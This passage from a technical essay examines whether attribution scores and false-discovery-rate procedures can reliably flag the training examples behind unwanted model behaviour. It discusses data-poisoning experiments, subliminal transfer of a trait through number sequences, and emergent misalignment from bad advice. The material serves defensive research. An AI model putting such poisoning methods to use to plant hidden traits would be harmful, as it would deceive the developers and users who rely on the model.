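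A larger computing budget would lengthen the list of flagged training examples by adding ones that hardly matter. Suppose a developer trains M models on random halves of the data and compares the models that saw a given example with those that didn't. If the rate of bad answers varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the estimated effect of the example has a standard error of 10/√M points. With 1,000 models this is about 0.3 points, which is too large to detect an example that adds 0.1 points. With 100,000 models it is about 0.03 points, so the same effect is about three standard errors from zero and the example would be flagged.

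A test of zero effect also tends to flag whatever is easiest to measure. *Multiple Testing Of Composite Null Hypotheses With High Dimensional Count Data* (Asare, Rudra and Habiger, 2026) describes a study in which researchers tested 778 kinds of soil bacteria for an association with wheat growth. Standard FDR methods flagged common bacteria with negligible associations and missed rarer ones with larger associations. The researchers wrongly concluded that the bacteria associated with growth were largely the same as the common ones. In another study, meant to find schools where test scores depended strongly on social background, the methods picked out the largest schools.

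The remedy is to state a minimum effect δ and test the null hypothesis that an example's effect is at most δ. Asare and colleagues use a two-sided version, whose null hypothesis is that the effect lies between −ε and ε. A one-sided version makes more sense for unwanted behavior, because some training examples can suppress the behavior. In each of the five lowest-ranked preference pairs in Goodfire's study, the preferred response refuses and the rejected one complies, so these pairs presumably taught the model to refuse. A two-sided test could correctly flag them as having an effect, but deleting them could make the model worse.

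Testing for zero effect and then dropping every flagged example whose estimated effect is below δ does not control the FDR at the chosen level. Degen and Medo (2025), in *Replicability of bulk RNA-Seq differential expression and enrichment analysis results*, warn of this problem and report that many geneticists use this method. An example whose true effect is just under δ has almost a 50% chance of an estimate above δ, so if there are thousands of such examples, they can fill the list. A proper test requires the estimate to exceed δ by a margin that depends on its standard error.

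The developer has to choose δ based on how large an effect they care about, because statistics can't determine it. A minimum effect also makes the near-duplicate problem worse. If δ is 1% of the full effect, each of the ten web pages counts as innocent even under the average-effect version, because its average effect is only 0.2%. The developer would have to apply the minimum to groups of examples instead.

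### Are there a few culprits to find?

All this assumes that the behavior has a limited number of causes in the training data, which is true by design when researchers plant them. Three studies from 2026 examined cases where this was less obvious, by selecting examples with attribution methods and retraining.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) studies a trait that passes from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. The researchers trained a teacher model to prefer one animal, such as the dog, and had it generate short sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers then named that animal more often when asked for its favorite. They tested three animals on each of three models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the data by scores from three gradient-based methods and trained students on different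 parts of each ranking, using ten random seeds per setting.

The results varied greatly. With EK-FAC, Qwen2.5 3B and dogs, training on the top 30% of the sequences produced the full effect, and students trained only on the lowest-ranked sequences named dogs less often than the original model. EK-FAC separated the sequences much less well for elephants. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, there was no statistically significant difference between students trained on EK-FAC's top tenth and those trained on its bottom tenth.

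Scoring individual tokens worked better. For Qwen and dogs, training on only the top 10% of tokens produced the full effect. Weckbecker and colleagues compared the scores with divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favorite animals would have written different numbers. These make up about 10% of the tokens and were the strongest signal overall. The causes seem to be concentrated in certain tokens but scattered over many sequences. If so, a short list of sequences will miss most of the causes, and a long one will include many harmless tokens.

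Paulo and colleagues asked whether all bad advice contributes equally to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, collected ten answers to each of 44 unrelated questions, and had another model judge the answers. They trained 12 models per setting, with different initializations and data orders. About 45% of the answers were misaligned after training on all the examples. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

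So the examples differ in influence, but no small group was responsible for the misalignment. A random 5% of the data (295 examples) produced the full effect. When the researchers sorted the data into ten equal parts by influence and trained on each part separately, misalignment declined fairly steadily from the most to the least influential part, with no sharp drop that could separate the responsible examples from the rest. If we divide the 45% evenly among the 5,900 examples, each accounts for less than 0.01 percentage points. Even a minimum effect of 0.1 points could leave the developer with no examples that qualify.

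The influential examples also depended on the model. On similar data about cars, the scores from most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A null hypothesis about effects therefore has to specify the model as well as the behavior.

Rosser and Lee tried to remove everyday habits from a model, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and tested seven behaviors with 100 questions each. For each behavior, they ranked the documents with several methods, including EK-FAC, a probe and a language model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Removing the top 10% generally worked no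 better than removing 10% at random, though refusing harmful requests was a clear exception.

Removing 10% of the documents didn't make the model validate feelings any less, even though only about 0.2% of the documents combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern".

### Poor scores or diffuse causes

If removing the flagged examples doesn't stop the unwanted behavior, the scores may have missed the examples that caused it, or no small set of examples may have caused it. Better scores would help only in the first case.

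One way to tell the difference is to test the scores on data where the examples causing the behavior are known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest. The FDP in the table counts every harmless conversation removed as a false discovery.

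| Removal method | Risky examples removed | FDP | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 29% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 32% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 24% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC did little better than random removal here, so poor scores could explain its failure on everyday habits. The probe and the judge did well, so poor scores are a less likely explanation for their failures. But this test was much easier than finding rare culprits, because half of the data was risky advice that a reader could recognize. The judge's success here doesn't show that it could find 50 culprits among 25,000 documents.

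Better evidence for diffuse causes comes from an experiment that didn't use scores. Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, and most of the habits still appeared, though some were weaker. Refusal, the behavior they could filter out, did not increase. They suggest that many of the habits were already present in the partly trained model as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant data brings them out. If so, the examples responsible are in an earlier training stage, and even a perfect ranking of the fine-tuning data would not find them. This explanation fits validating feelings less well, because Rosser and Lee think the model did learn that habit during fine-tuning. Poor scores may have contributed to the failure to filter it out.

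The results of Paulo and colleagues also suggest diffuse causes. Their scores were informative: compared with training on a random tenth of the examples, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Yet removing the most influential fifth had little effect, because the remaining examples were enough to cause the behavior. In the subliminal learning experiments, however, poor scores better explain at least some failures. The data for dogs and elephants contained about the same share of divergence tokens, but EK-FAC found a concentrated signal only for dogs.

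Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* shows that whether a flag is false can depend on what a developer does with the flagged examples. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with responses from a stronger Gemini model. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of two available responses mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced the Gemini responses to these prompts with responses from other models, the confusion disappeared. When they dropped the prompts instead, almost nothing changed, perhaps because milder versions of the behavior in the remaining responses filled the gap. Flagging the 734 examples as a group is therefore a false discovery if the null hypothesis is that removing them has no effect, but a true discovery if it is that replacing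 their responses has no effect.

Before computing any scores, a developer can get some idea of whether a few examples cause the behavior by training a few dozen models on random 5% subsets of the data. If ten near-duplicates cause the behavior and any one is enough, about 40% of the models will show it. If the cause is as diffuse as in the experiments with bad advice, nearly all the models will show the behavior to a similar degree, apart from seed noise. If none of them shows it, the behavior needs more examples than a 5% subset contains. The cause could then be 250 planted documents or a weak contribution from most of the dataset, and the developer would need larger subsets or a direct test of suspected groups to distinguish between them.

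## Given a p-value for every example, what can FDR procedures promise?

Suppose a developer has chosen a null hypothesis and has a valid p-value for each of a million training examples, although such p-values are hard to get from retraining noise or from clean examples. The developer can then pick a target level q, such as 10%, and apply a procedure meant to keep the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below q. But p-values from the same model probably depend on each other, and the FDR may then exceed q. Even when the procedure does keep the FDR at or below q, the FDR is an average over many audits, so the share of false discoveries in the developer's one list can be higher.

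### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The standard procedure is the one Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. For m examples, it has three steps.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the kth smallest p(k).
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) is at most qk/m.
3. Flag the k examples with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

The word "largest" matters in the second step. An exercise in Hemerik's *Multiple Testing* (2026) gives five p-values: 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720. With q at 0.05, their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The two smallest p-values miss their limits, but the third meets its own, so the procedure flags all three.

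In effect, the procedure estimates the false discovery proportion (FDP) at every cut-off. A developer who flags every example with a p-value of t or less should expect at most mt false flags. Dividing mt by the number of flags gives an estimate of the FDP, and the procedure picks the highest cut-off at which this estimate is no more than q. With a million examples and q at 10%, a list of 250 requires p-values of at most 0.000025. About 25 innocent examples in a million have p-values that low by chance, which is a tenth of the list.

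A fixed cut-off of 0.05, the usual standard for a single test, would produce about 50,000 false flags. The much stricter Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of examples to keep the chance of even one false flag at 5%, so every flag needs a p-value of at most 0.00000005. If innocent examples' scores followed a normal distribution, a culprit would have to score about 4.1 standard deviations above their mean to be among the 250 examples flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg, and 5.3 to be flagged by Bonferroni.

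Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short proof that the procedure works when the p-values are independent. Take one innocent example, imagine setting its p-value to zero, and let r be the length of the resulting list. The procedure flags the example exactly when its real p-value is at most qr/m, and the list then has r flags. Because the p-value is independent of the others, it is also independent of r, so the chance of a flag is qr/m. A false flag in a list of r adds 1/r to the FDP. On average, then, each innocent example adds (qr/m) · (1/r) = q/m, whatever r happens to be. Summing over the innocent examples gives

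FDR = q · (number of innocent examples / m).

(If the innocent p-values tend to be larger than they need to be, the FDR is lower.) With 250 culprits in a million examples and q at 10%, the FDR is 9.9975%. This figure doesn't depend on how clearly the culprits stand out. A weak detector produces a shorter list, or an empty one, but not a higher FDR. None of the cut-off rules in common use can guarantee this.

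### Scores that move together

Influence scores are unlikely to be independent, because they all come from one trained model and all depend on the gradient for one observed behavior. If a different random seed changed this gradient, it would change a million scores at once, and the scores of examples with similar gradients would move together.

The same bound holds under one kind of dependence, which statisticians call positive regression dependence on the subset of true nulls (PRDS). Call a set of possible p-value lists "increasing" if raising some of the p-values never takes a list out of the set. PRDS requires that, for every innocent example i and every increasing set A, the probability

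P(all the p-values together lie in A | p-value of i ≤ x)

never falls as x rises. Roughly, a low p-value for an innocent example may make low p-values elsewhere more likely, but never less likely. For one-sided tests on normally distributed scores, it is enough that no innocent example's score has a negative correlation with any other score, as *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) explains.

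Near-duplicate web pages satisfy this condition among themselves, because their scores rise and fall together. But some examples promote the unwanted behavior and others suppress it. The gradients of these two groups point in roughly opposite directions, so a change that raises one group's scores lowers the other's. A full set of influence scores therefore probably violates PRDS.

Without any condition on dependence, the FDR can be higher than q. An innocent p-value falls between q(j − 1)/m and qj/m with probability q/m, and the procedure can then flag the example only in a list of at least j. In the worst case, the list has exactly j flags every time this happens, and the false flag adds 1/j to the FDP. Summing over all j, the example's average contribution grows from q/m to

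(q/m) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the FDR is at most q times this factor, which is about 14.4 for a million examples. They correct for it by running the procedure at q/14.4, which guarantees an FDR of at most q under any dependence. The 250th flag then needs a p-value of at most 0.0000017 instead of 0.000025. The factor grows slowly with dataset size, to about 19.4 for 155 million documents. Wang notes that the bound can't be improved in general.

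Real scores may raise the FDR much less than the worst case does. For two-sided tests on normally distributed scores, statisticians believed for about twenty years that the uncorrected procedure keeps the FDR at or below q under any correlation. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a proof that GPT-5.6 Pro found. In the counterexample, one random factor shifts the scores of all the innocent examples in one direction and the other scores in the opposite direction. The FDR exceeds q only slightly: with q at 1%, it is above 1.04%.

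In *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, Wei (2026) proves that if the innocent scores are jointly normal, the procedure's FDR has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of examples. At q = 10%, the limit is about 63% for two-sided tests and 87% for one-sided tests. To guarantee an FDR of 10%, a developer would have to set q to about 0.75% for two-sided tests or 0.38% for one-sided tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction requires 0.69% for a million examples and doesn't assume normality. One-sided tests suit a search for examples that promote a behavior, where Wei's bound has no advantage over Benjamini–Yekutieli with a million examples.

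Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, explains why the average FDP usually stays near its target in genetics. When correlation makes innocent scores more extreme than usual, the list tends to grow along with the number of false flags, so their ratio changes less. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between scores, the average FDP moves by only about 1% of its target. But the analysis assumes that the procedure flags a substantial fraction of the hypotheses. It doesn't cover a list of a few hundred flags in a million, so a developer who skips the correction for such a list is relying on experience from other fields.

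Other methods restore exact control when the dependence is known, according to *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026). To use them with influence scores, a developer would first have to find out how a million scores vary together.

### Estimating what innocent examples look like

The factor for the share of innocent examples means that the procedure is slightly too strict. If half the examples were culprits, a target of 10% would give an FDR of only 5%, and the developer could double q. John Storey proposed estimating the share from the data. Few culprits have p-values above 0.5, while about half of the innocent examples do, so

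estimated innocent share = (number of p-values above 0.5) / (0.5 · m).

The developer then divides q by this estimate. If 250 of a million examples are culprits, even dividing by the exact share of non-culprits would raise the cut-off for a list of 250 only from 0.000025 to 0.00002500625. The estimate also has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points when the p-values are independent, which is four times the culprits' share of the examples. Storey's method can help when a fine-tuning set contains many bad examples, but not when culprits are rare.

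Bradley Efron's methods use the scores for more than this. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, treats the scores as a mixture of two groups. If π₀ is the innocent share, f₀(s) the density of innocent scores at s, and f(s) the density of all scores at s, then

local false discovery rate at s = π₀ · f₀(s) / f(s).

The local false discovery rate is the probability that an example with score s is innocent. It helps a reviewer decide whether a particular flag is worth checking, which the FDR of a whole list can't do. The flags nearest the cut-off are usually much less reliable than the average flag. In a study of 6,033 genes and prostate cancer, Efron found that the local rate at the cut-off was about twice the overall rate for scores beyond it. He suggests reporting only cases with a local rate of 20% or less.

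Both kinds of rate require f₀. In genetics, f₀ often comes from theory, but Efron shows that the theoretical curve can be badly wrong. In a comparison of two types of breast cancer, the scores of 3,226 genes spread much more widely than theory predicted. He therefore fitted a normal curve to the central peak of the scores, assuming that most scores there come from innocent cases, and used this "empirical null" as f₀. At q = 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flagged 107 genes with the theoretical curve and none with the empirical null. In a study of HIV, where the scores spread less widely than expected, switching to the empirical null raised the number of flags from 22 to 180.

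An empirical null looks attractive for influence scores because it needs no retrained models and no examples known to be clean. It is also easier to estimate when culprits are rare. Roquain and Verzelen (2019) prove in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* that a fitted normal curve can work about as well as the true one only if the number of culprits is below the order of n/log n, where n is the number of examples. For a million examples, n/log n is about 72,000, far more than 250 culprits.

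However, this result assumes that the scores of innocent examples are independent and follow a normal distribution even in the tail. The normal curve is fitted to the middle of the distribution, while the cut-off for a list of 250 lies about four standard deviations away. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examined the 500 highest scores among more than 5 million training sequences and found that, for most queries, they followed a power law, which falls far more slowly than a normal curve.

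An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the scores of a million innocent examples follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has a power-law tail. If a developer fits a normal curve to the peak and sets the cut-off where that curve predicts 25 innocent examples, about 7,000 innocent examples will exceed it. Because this surplus would look like evidence of culprits, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would loosen the cut-off further. Even if the resulting list included all 250 culprits, more than 96% of the examples on it would be innocent.

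The top 500 scores in the 2023 study may include sequences that influenced the model, so the power law doesn't prove that innocent scores have a heavy tail. Efron points out that if f₀ can have any shape, many different splits between innocent and other cases fit the data equally well. To find out whether the tail is heavy, the developer therefore needs information beyond these scores, such as the scores of examples known to be clean.

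### The average and the list in hand

A valid FDR guarantee doesn't determine how many flags in a particular list are false. If the p-values are independent and the list has about 250 flags, the FDP will usually be between 6% and 14%, which is close enough to the 10% target for most purposes. But an FDR of 10% is also compatible with nine audits that produce no false flags and a tenth in which every flag is false.

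When there are no culprits, every flag is false, so the FDP is either zero or 100%, and an FDR of 10% means that one audit in ten produces a list. Suppose a developer audits 100 behaviors, only ten of which come from a few identifiable examples. The other 90 audits will produce about nine lists, all entirely false. If the ten real cases each produce a list too, almost half of the 19 lists contain no culprits, although the average FDP over all 100 audits is about 10%.

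With independent p-values, about four in five of those false lists would have just one flag, which might make the developer suspicious. Dependence can make the lists longer. If 200 innocent pages are near-duplicates, whatever pushes one past the cut-off will probably push the rest past it too. Positive dependence of this kind doesn't raise the FDR above q, but it concentrates the false flags in a few bad lists.

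Efron simulated 1,000 datasets with 3,000 scores each, correlated about as strongly as in the breast cancer study. At q = 10%, the average FDP was 9.1%, but it was 3% in the 50 datasets where the scores were least spread out and 29% in the 50 where they were most spread out. Sun found even greater variation in 1,000 datasets with noise from real liver samples. The average FDP was 8%, but it was 27% in the worst fifth of the datasets and 1.5% in the best fifth.

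The spread of the scores can also be used to estimate the FDP of a single list. Sun fits a flexible curve to the correlated noise, and across the liver datasets the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true FDP. For a well-known leukemia study, the method estimated that 54% of the 1,579 genes flagged at q = 10% were false discoveries. Such estimates are a useful warning but not a guarantee, and they again depend on a fitted curve for the noise.

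A stronger guarantee would limit the FDP with high probability, for instance to at most 10% with 95% confidence. Any bound on the FDR implies a weak version of this, because the chance that the FDP reaches x is at most FDR/x. An FDR of 10% still allows a 20% chance that at least half the list is false. To be 95% confident of an FDP below 10% using this bound, the developer would have to lower the FDR to 0.5%.

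A method by Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano, which Hemerik describes, targets the FDP directly. To keep it at or below γ with probability 1 − α, the method compares the ith smallest p-value with

(⌊γi⌋ + 1) · α / (m + ⌊γi⌋ + 1 − i),

where ⌊γi⌋ is γi rounded down. It goes through the p-values from the smallest up and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. The first limit is α/m, the same as Bonferroni's, so without at least one extremely small p-value the list stays empty.

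The table gives the largest p-value each guarantee allows in a list of 250 examples chosen from a million. The fourth row uses another result by Wei, which directly limits the chance of a high FDP.

| Guarantee | Dependence allowed | Largest p-value, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| FDR at most 10% (Benjamini–Hochberg) | none, or PRDS | 25 |
| FDR at most 10% (Benjamini–Yekutieli) | any | 1.7 |
| FDP at most 10%, with 95% confidence (Lehmann–Romano) | none, or PRDS | 1.3 |
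| FDP below 10%, with 95% confidence (Wei, one-sided tests) | any, if innocent scores are jointly normal | 0.23 |
| No false flags, with 95% confidence (Bonferroni) | any | 0.05 |

Bounding the FDP of one list thus reduces power about as much as protecting against arbitrary dependence, and doing both reduces it far more. An FDP bound can still allow a much longer list than Bonferroni. Hemerik tested 4,088 bacterial genes for a link to vitamin B2 production. Bonferroni flagged 53, while the Lehmann–Romano method flagged 103, with 95% confidence that at most 10% of them were false. A method that estimated the dependence between genes by repeatedly shuffling the production data flagged 201 with the same guarantee.

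Related methods bound the number of false flags in every possible subset of the examples simultaneously, so researchers can choose a subset after seeing the results. In the same data, one of them showed with 95% confidence that at least 90 of the 100 genes with the smallest p-values were true discoveries. A developer who noticed that 60 of the flagged documents came from one website could check the bound for those 60 before accusing its owner.

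## Can an influence score be turned into a p-value?

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a p-value for every example, but attribution methods produce influence scores. To convert a score into a p-value, a developer has to know how often an example that didn't contribute to the behavior would score at least as high. For linear regression, statisticians have a formula for this that applies to the most influential group of examples. No such formula exists for deep networks, and f-INE, a recent method that defines influence through a hypothesis test, doesn't produce valid p-values either. Repeated retraining can produce them, but only for a limited number of suspected examples or with a very large number of runs.

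### Why innocent scores have no known distribution

A drug trial assigns patients to the drug at random, so statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce. Influence scores come with no such calculation. A score is a product of gradients, and its size depends on things unrelated to whether the example contributed to the unwanted behavior, such as the length of a response. Scores for harmless examples may not center on zero, since an ordinary English document could slightly raise the probability of any fluent English answer, including a harmful one.

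The scores also vary with the random seed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training on one dataset can yield many different models, so removing an example changes the distribution of possible models.

Approximating influence adds errors that don't average out over seeds. The influence formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, but Kreer, Wu and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* that a neural network's Hessian is singular, so the inverse is ill-defined. Practical methods replace it with a well-defined substitute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the resulting scores often correlate well with the true effects but are wrong in scale by a large factor. The scale error doesn't affect a ranking, but it prevents a developer from comparing a score with the size of the seed noise.

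Influence scores also depend on which limited set of prompts a developer uses to measure the behavior. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) computed scores with different random samples of 2,000 prompts. The gap in average score between examples with different labels ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even its direction depended on the sample. The paper treats these results as indicative and recommends larger sets of prompts. The training data is also a sample, and another sample from the same sources would contain different extreme examples.

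The null hypothesis determines which variation a p-value must account for. If the null is that removing an example from this dataset changes nothing, the data is fixed and the seed varies. If the null is that an example is no more influential than expected in data of this kind, the data has to vary as well.

### How large is seed noise?

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured seed noise on datasets small enough to test every example. They trained image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, left out one training image at a time, and recorded the change in loss on each test image. They trained the network ten times with and without each image, keeping five checkpoints per run, then used a t-test to check whether the average change differed from zero.

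The table shows the average p-value over all pairs of a training image and a test image for a small two-layer network. The last two columns show the results of the same test on influence scores instead of actual changes in loss. The gradient cosine is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two images.

| Data | What varied between runs | Actual retraining | Influence functions | Gradient cosine |
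|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | initialization | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Digits | composition of batches | 0.025 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Photographs | initialization | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| Photographs | composition of batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

If no image had any effect, exact p-values would average 0.5. Ten runs therefore couldn't distinguish an image's effect from noise for most pairs of photographs. Noise mattered more in larger models. When only the batches varied, the average p-value for digits rose from 0.025 in the two-layer network to 0.370 in a three-layer one and 0.786 in a vision transformer.

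These p-values are only rough, as the averages well above 0.5 suggest. The formula treats all 2,500 pairs of a model trained with the image and one trained without it as independent, which can make the p-values too small. But both groups of models start from the same initializations, which makes their averages more alike than the formula assumes and can make the p-values too large.

Repeating the attribution with several seeds isn't enough. For example, the gradient cosine's scores for the digits hardly changed between initializations, even though the real effects changed, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident. A test on such scores can show that an example's average score differs from zero, but this doesn't show that the example has any effect.

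Nguyen and colleagues also found that no method's average score correlated with the average effect of retraining in the digit experiment they examined most closely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain such results more hopefully, suggesting that the effects are real but too small to see in a few runs. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, using 500 seeds, then retrained it, leaving out one of four examples each time. They predicted the effects with unrolled differentiation, which tracks how an example's weight affects the parameters through every training step. The predictions were almost uncorrelated with the outcomes in individual runs, but when the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%. With only four examples, though, a correlation of at least 90% would appear about 5% of the time even if the predictions and outcomes were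 unrelated.

Fixing the seed may not avoid the noise, because removing one example can shift the steps at which later examples appear, and this small change can lead to a very different model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether influence scores describe a particular run or the average run. They trained ten models, each with its own seed, on 50,000 photographs and used influence functions to choose 5,000 photographs to remove. A single list based on the average score over all ten models improved accuracy more, on average, than a separate list tailored to each seed. If the scores had described individual runs accurately, the tailored lists should have done at least as well.

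Even with unlimited runs, the developer must decide what "changes nothing" means. An example could leave the average behavior unchanged but make it less predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by how much their removal changed the average output, and separately by how much it changed the variance. Only 8–11% of the subsets in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other.

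### Influence as a hypothesis test: f-INE

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) builds seed noise into the definition of influence. Suppose someone trains a model either on a dataset D or on D without a set of examples S, and tells an observer only the model's loss on a test input. If S has no effect, the observer can only guess whether S was in the training data. The easier it is to tell, the more influential S is.

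Their null hypothesis is that the model trained on all of D, and the alternative is that it trained without S. The observer can make two errors:

- α is the probability of concluding that S was absent when it was present.
- β is the probability of concluding that S was present when it was absent.

A stricter rule lowers α but raises β. The trade-off curve gives the lowest achievable β for each α. If S has no effect, the curve is β = 1 − α, the same as guessing.

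The curve contains information that an average omits. Panda and colleagues imagine two examples with the same average effect. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. A developer who plans to retrain once should care more about removing the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best should care more about removing the second.

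Comparing whole curves is awkward because they can cross, so Panda and colleagues reduce each curve to a single number, μ. If the losses with and without S follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by μ, then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

at every point on the curve, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. When μ is 0, the observer can only guess. With α at 5%, the observer detects the absence of S 26% of the time if μ is 1 and 91% of the time if μ is 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

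The reason for using normal distributions comes from privacy research, where the same trade-off curve measures how well an attacker can tell whether someone's record was in a dataset. Training consists of many small updates, and each provides a little evidence about whether S is present. Under certain conditions, the combined trade-off curve approaches the normal one as the number of updates grows, much as a sum of many small random numbers approaches a normal distribution. If S has influence μ at each of k steps, its total influence is at most μ√k.

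Estimating μ directly would require hundreds of training runs with S and hundreds without it. The f-INE algorithm instead takes its samples from different points in one run:

1. Train a model on all the data, including S, and save checkpoints along the way. Train an auxiliary model in the same way from a different initialization.
2. At each checkpoint, draw a random batch and add S to it. Measure how closely the gradients of these examples align, on average, with the gradient of the test input. Repeat this with a random batch that doesn't contain S.
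3. Subtract the auxiliary model's alignment from both values, to reduce the correlation between successive checkpoints.
4. Try many thresholds for telling the values with S from those without it. Compute α, β and μ at each threshold, and keep the μ that is largest in magnitude.

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, using LIMA, a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 examples. For each of two topics, Joe Biden and abortion, they added 50 instructions with subtly negative responses. They fine-tuned the model with three seeds and computed the influence of every example on ten test questions per topic. For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints.

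They seem to have mixed both topics into one dataset, since they tested one poisoned model on both. If so, the dataset had about 1,100 examples, and the top 20% contained about 220.

| Ranking | Biden instructions in the top 220 | FDP |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 77% |
| f-INE | about 30 | 86% |
| LESS | 22 | 90% |
| Random | 10 | 95% |

With separate datasets of 1,050 examples, f-INE's FDP would also be about 86%. Flagged abortion instructions are false discoveries in these figures because they concern a different behavior. Even if f-INE flagged all 50 of them and they counted as correct, the FDP would be 64%.

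f-INE therefore improved on LESS without producing a list that anyone could trust example by example. In another test, where 20% of a set of handwritten digits had wrong labels, its recall was only 0.05% better than that of TracIn, the older method on which LESS is based.

f-INE also doesn't provide a p-value for the hypothesis that an example is innocent. Its null hypothesis is that S was in the training data, so setting α to 5% limits how often an observer wrongly concludes that S was missing, not how often a developer flags an innocent example. To limit false flags, the null hypothesis would have to be that the distributions with and without S are the same (μ = 0).

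Both of the algorithm's models train on S throughout, and only the batches used to measure gradients differ, so the algorithm doesn't sample from models trained without S either. If ten near-duplicates teach the same behavior, a batch containing one of them may stand out even though removing that one from training wouldn't change the behavior.

Choosing the largest μ over all thresholds adds another problem, because chance alone will usually make that maximum larger than zero. Suppose 50 of 100 values with S and 54 of 100 without it lie above some threshold. The formula gives a μ of 0.10. If the counts are 1 and 5 instead, the difference is still four checkpoints, but μ is 0.68. A few unusual checkpoints can therefore determine the result. If no value in one group exceeds the threshold, the formula can give infinity, so the software needs a rule for this case.

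Panda and colleagues regard this sensitivity to tails as a strength. In their example, LESS gave a biased short story about Biden's childhood a score of only 0.04, but f-INE gave it a μ of 2.64, because the two distributions had similar averages but different tails. The p-value for this μ depends on how often innocent examples reach a maximum of 2.64, which f-INE does not estimate. It would therefore be wrong to treat 2.64 as a standard normal test statistic, which would give a p-value of 0.004.

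f-INE's scores did vary less between seeds. Over the whole dataset, their standard deviation relative to their mean was 64% lower than for LESS. But stable scores can still be wrong, as the gradient cosine showed.

### Is the most influential set too influential?

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) derives a p-value, though for linear regression rather than neural networks. Fitting a linear regression twice to the same data gives the same result, so the p-value accounts for variation from sampling the data, not from random seeds. The null hypothesis is that the most influential set of a given size has no more influence than sampling variation would produce.

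Linear regression also removes the approximation error, because the influence of a set has an exact formula. With a single explanatory variable x, measured from its mean, the influence of a set S on the slope is

Δ(S) = (sum of xᵢrᵢ over the examples in S) / (sum of xₙ² over the examples not in S).

Here rᵢ is the residual, the difference between an example's actual outcome and the regression's prediction. An example contributes a lot if its x is unusual and the line fits it badly. Removing S also makes the denominator smaller, which amplifies the change. Ordinary influence functions ignore this amplification, one reason they tend to underestimate the influence of sets. For several variables, the formula becomes

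Δ(S) = (X₋ₛᵀX₋ₛ)⁻¹ Xₛᵀrₛ,

where Xₛ and X₋ₛ hold the variables for the examples inside and outside S, and rₛ holds the residuals for S.

The set under suspicion is the one with the largest Δ, so a developer has to compare it with other maxima and not with typical sets. For example, the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is usually about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, a level that a single draw reaches less than once in 1,000 attempts. Extreme-value theory describes how such maxima behave in large samples. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that two distributions are possible here:

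- If the set has a fixed size and either x or the residuals have a power-law tail, the maximum follows a Fréchet distribution, which has a power-law tail too.
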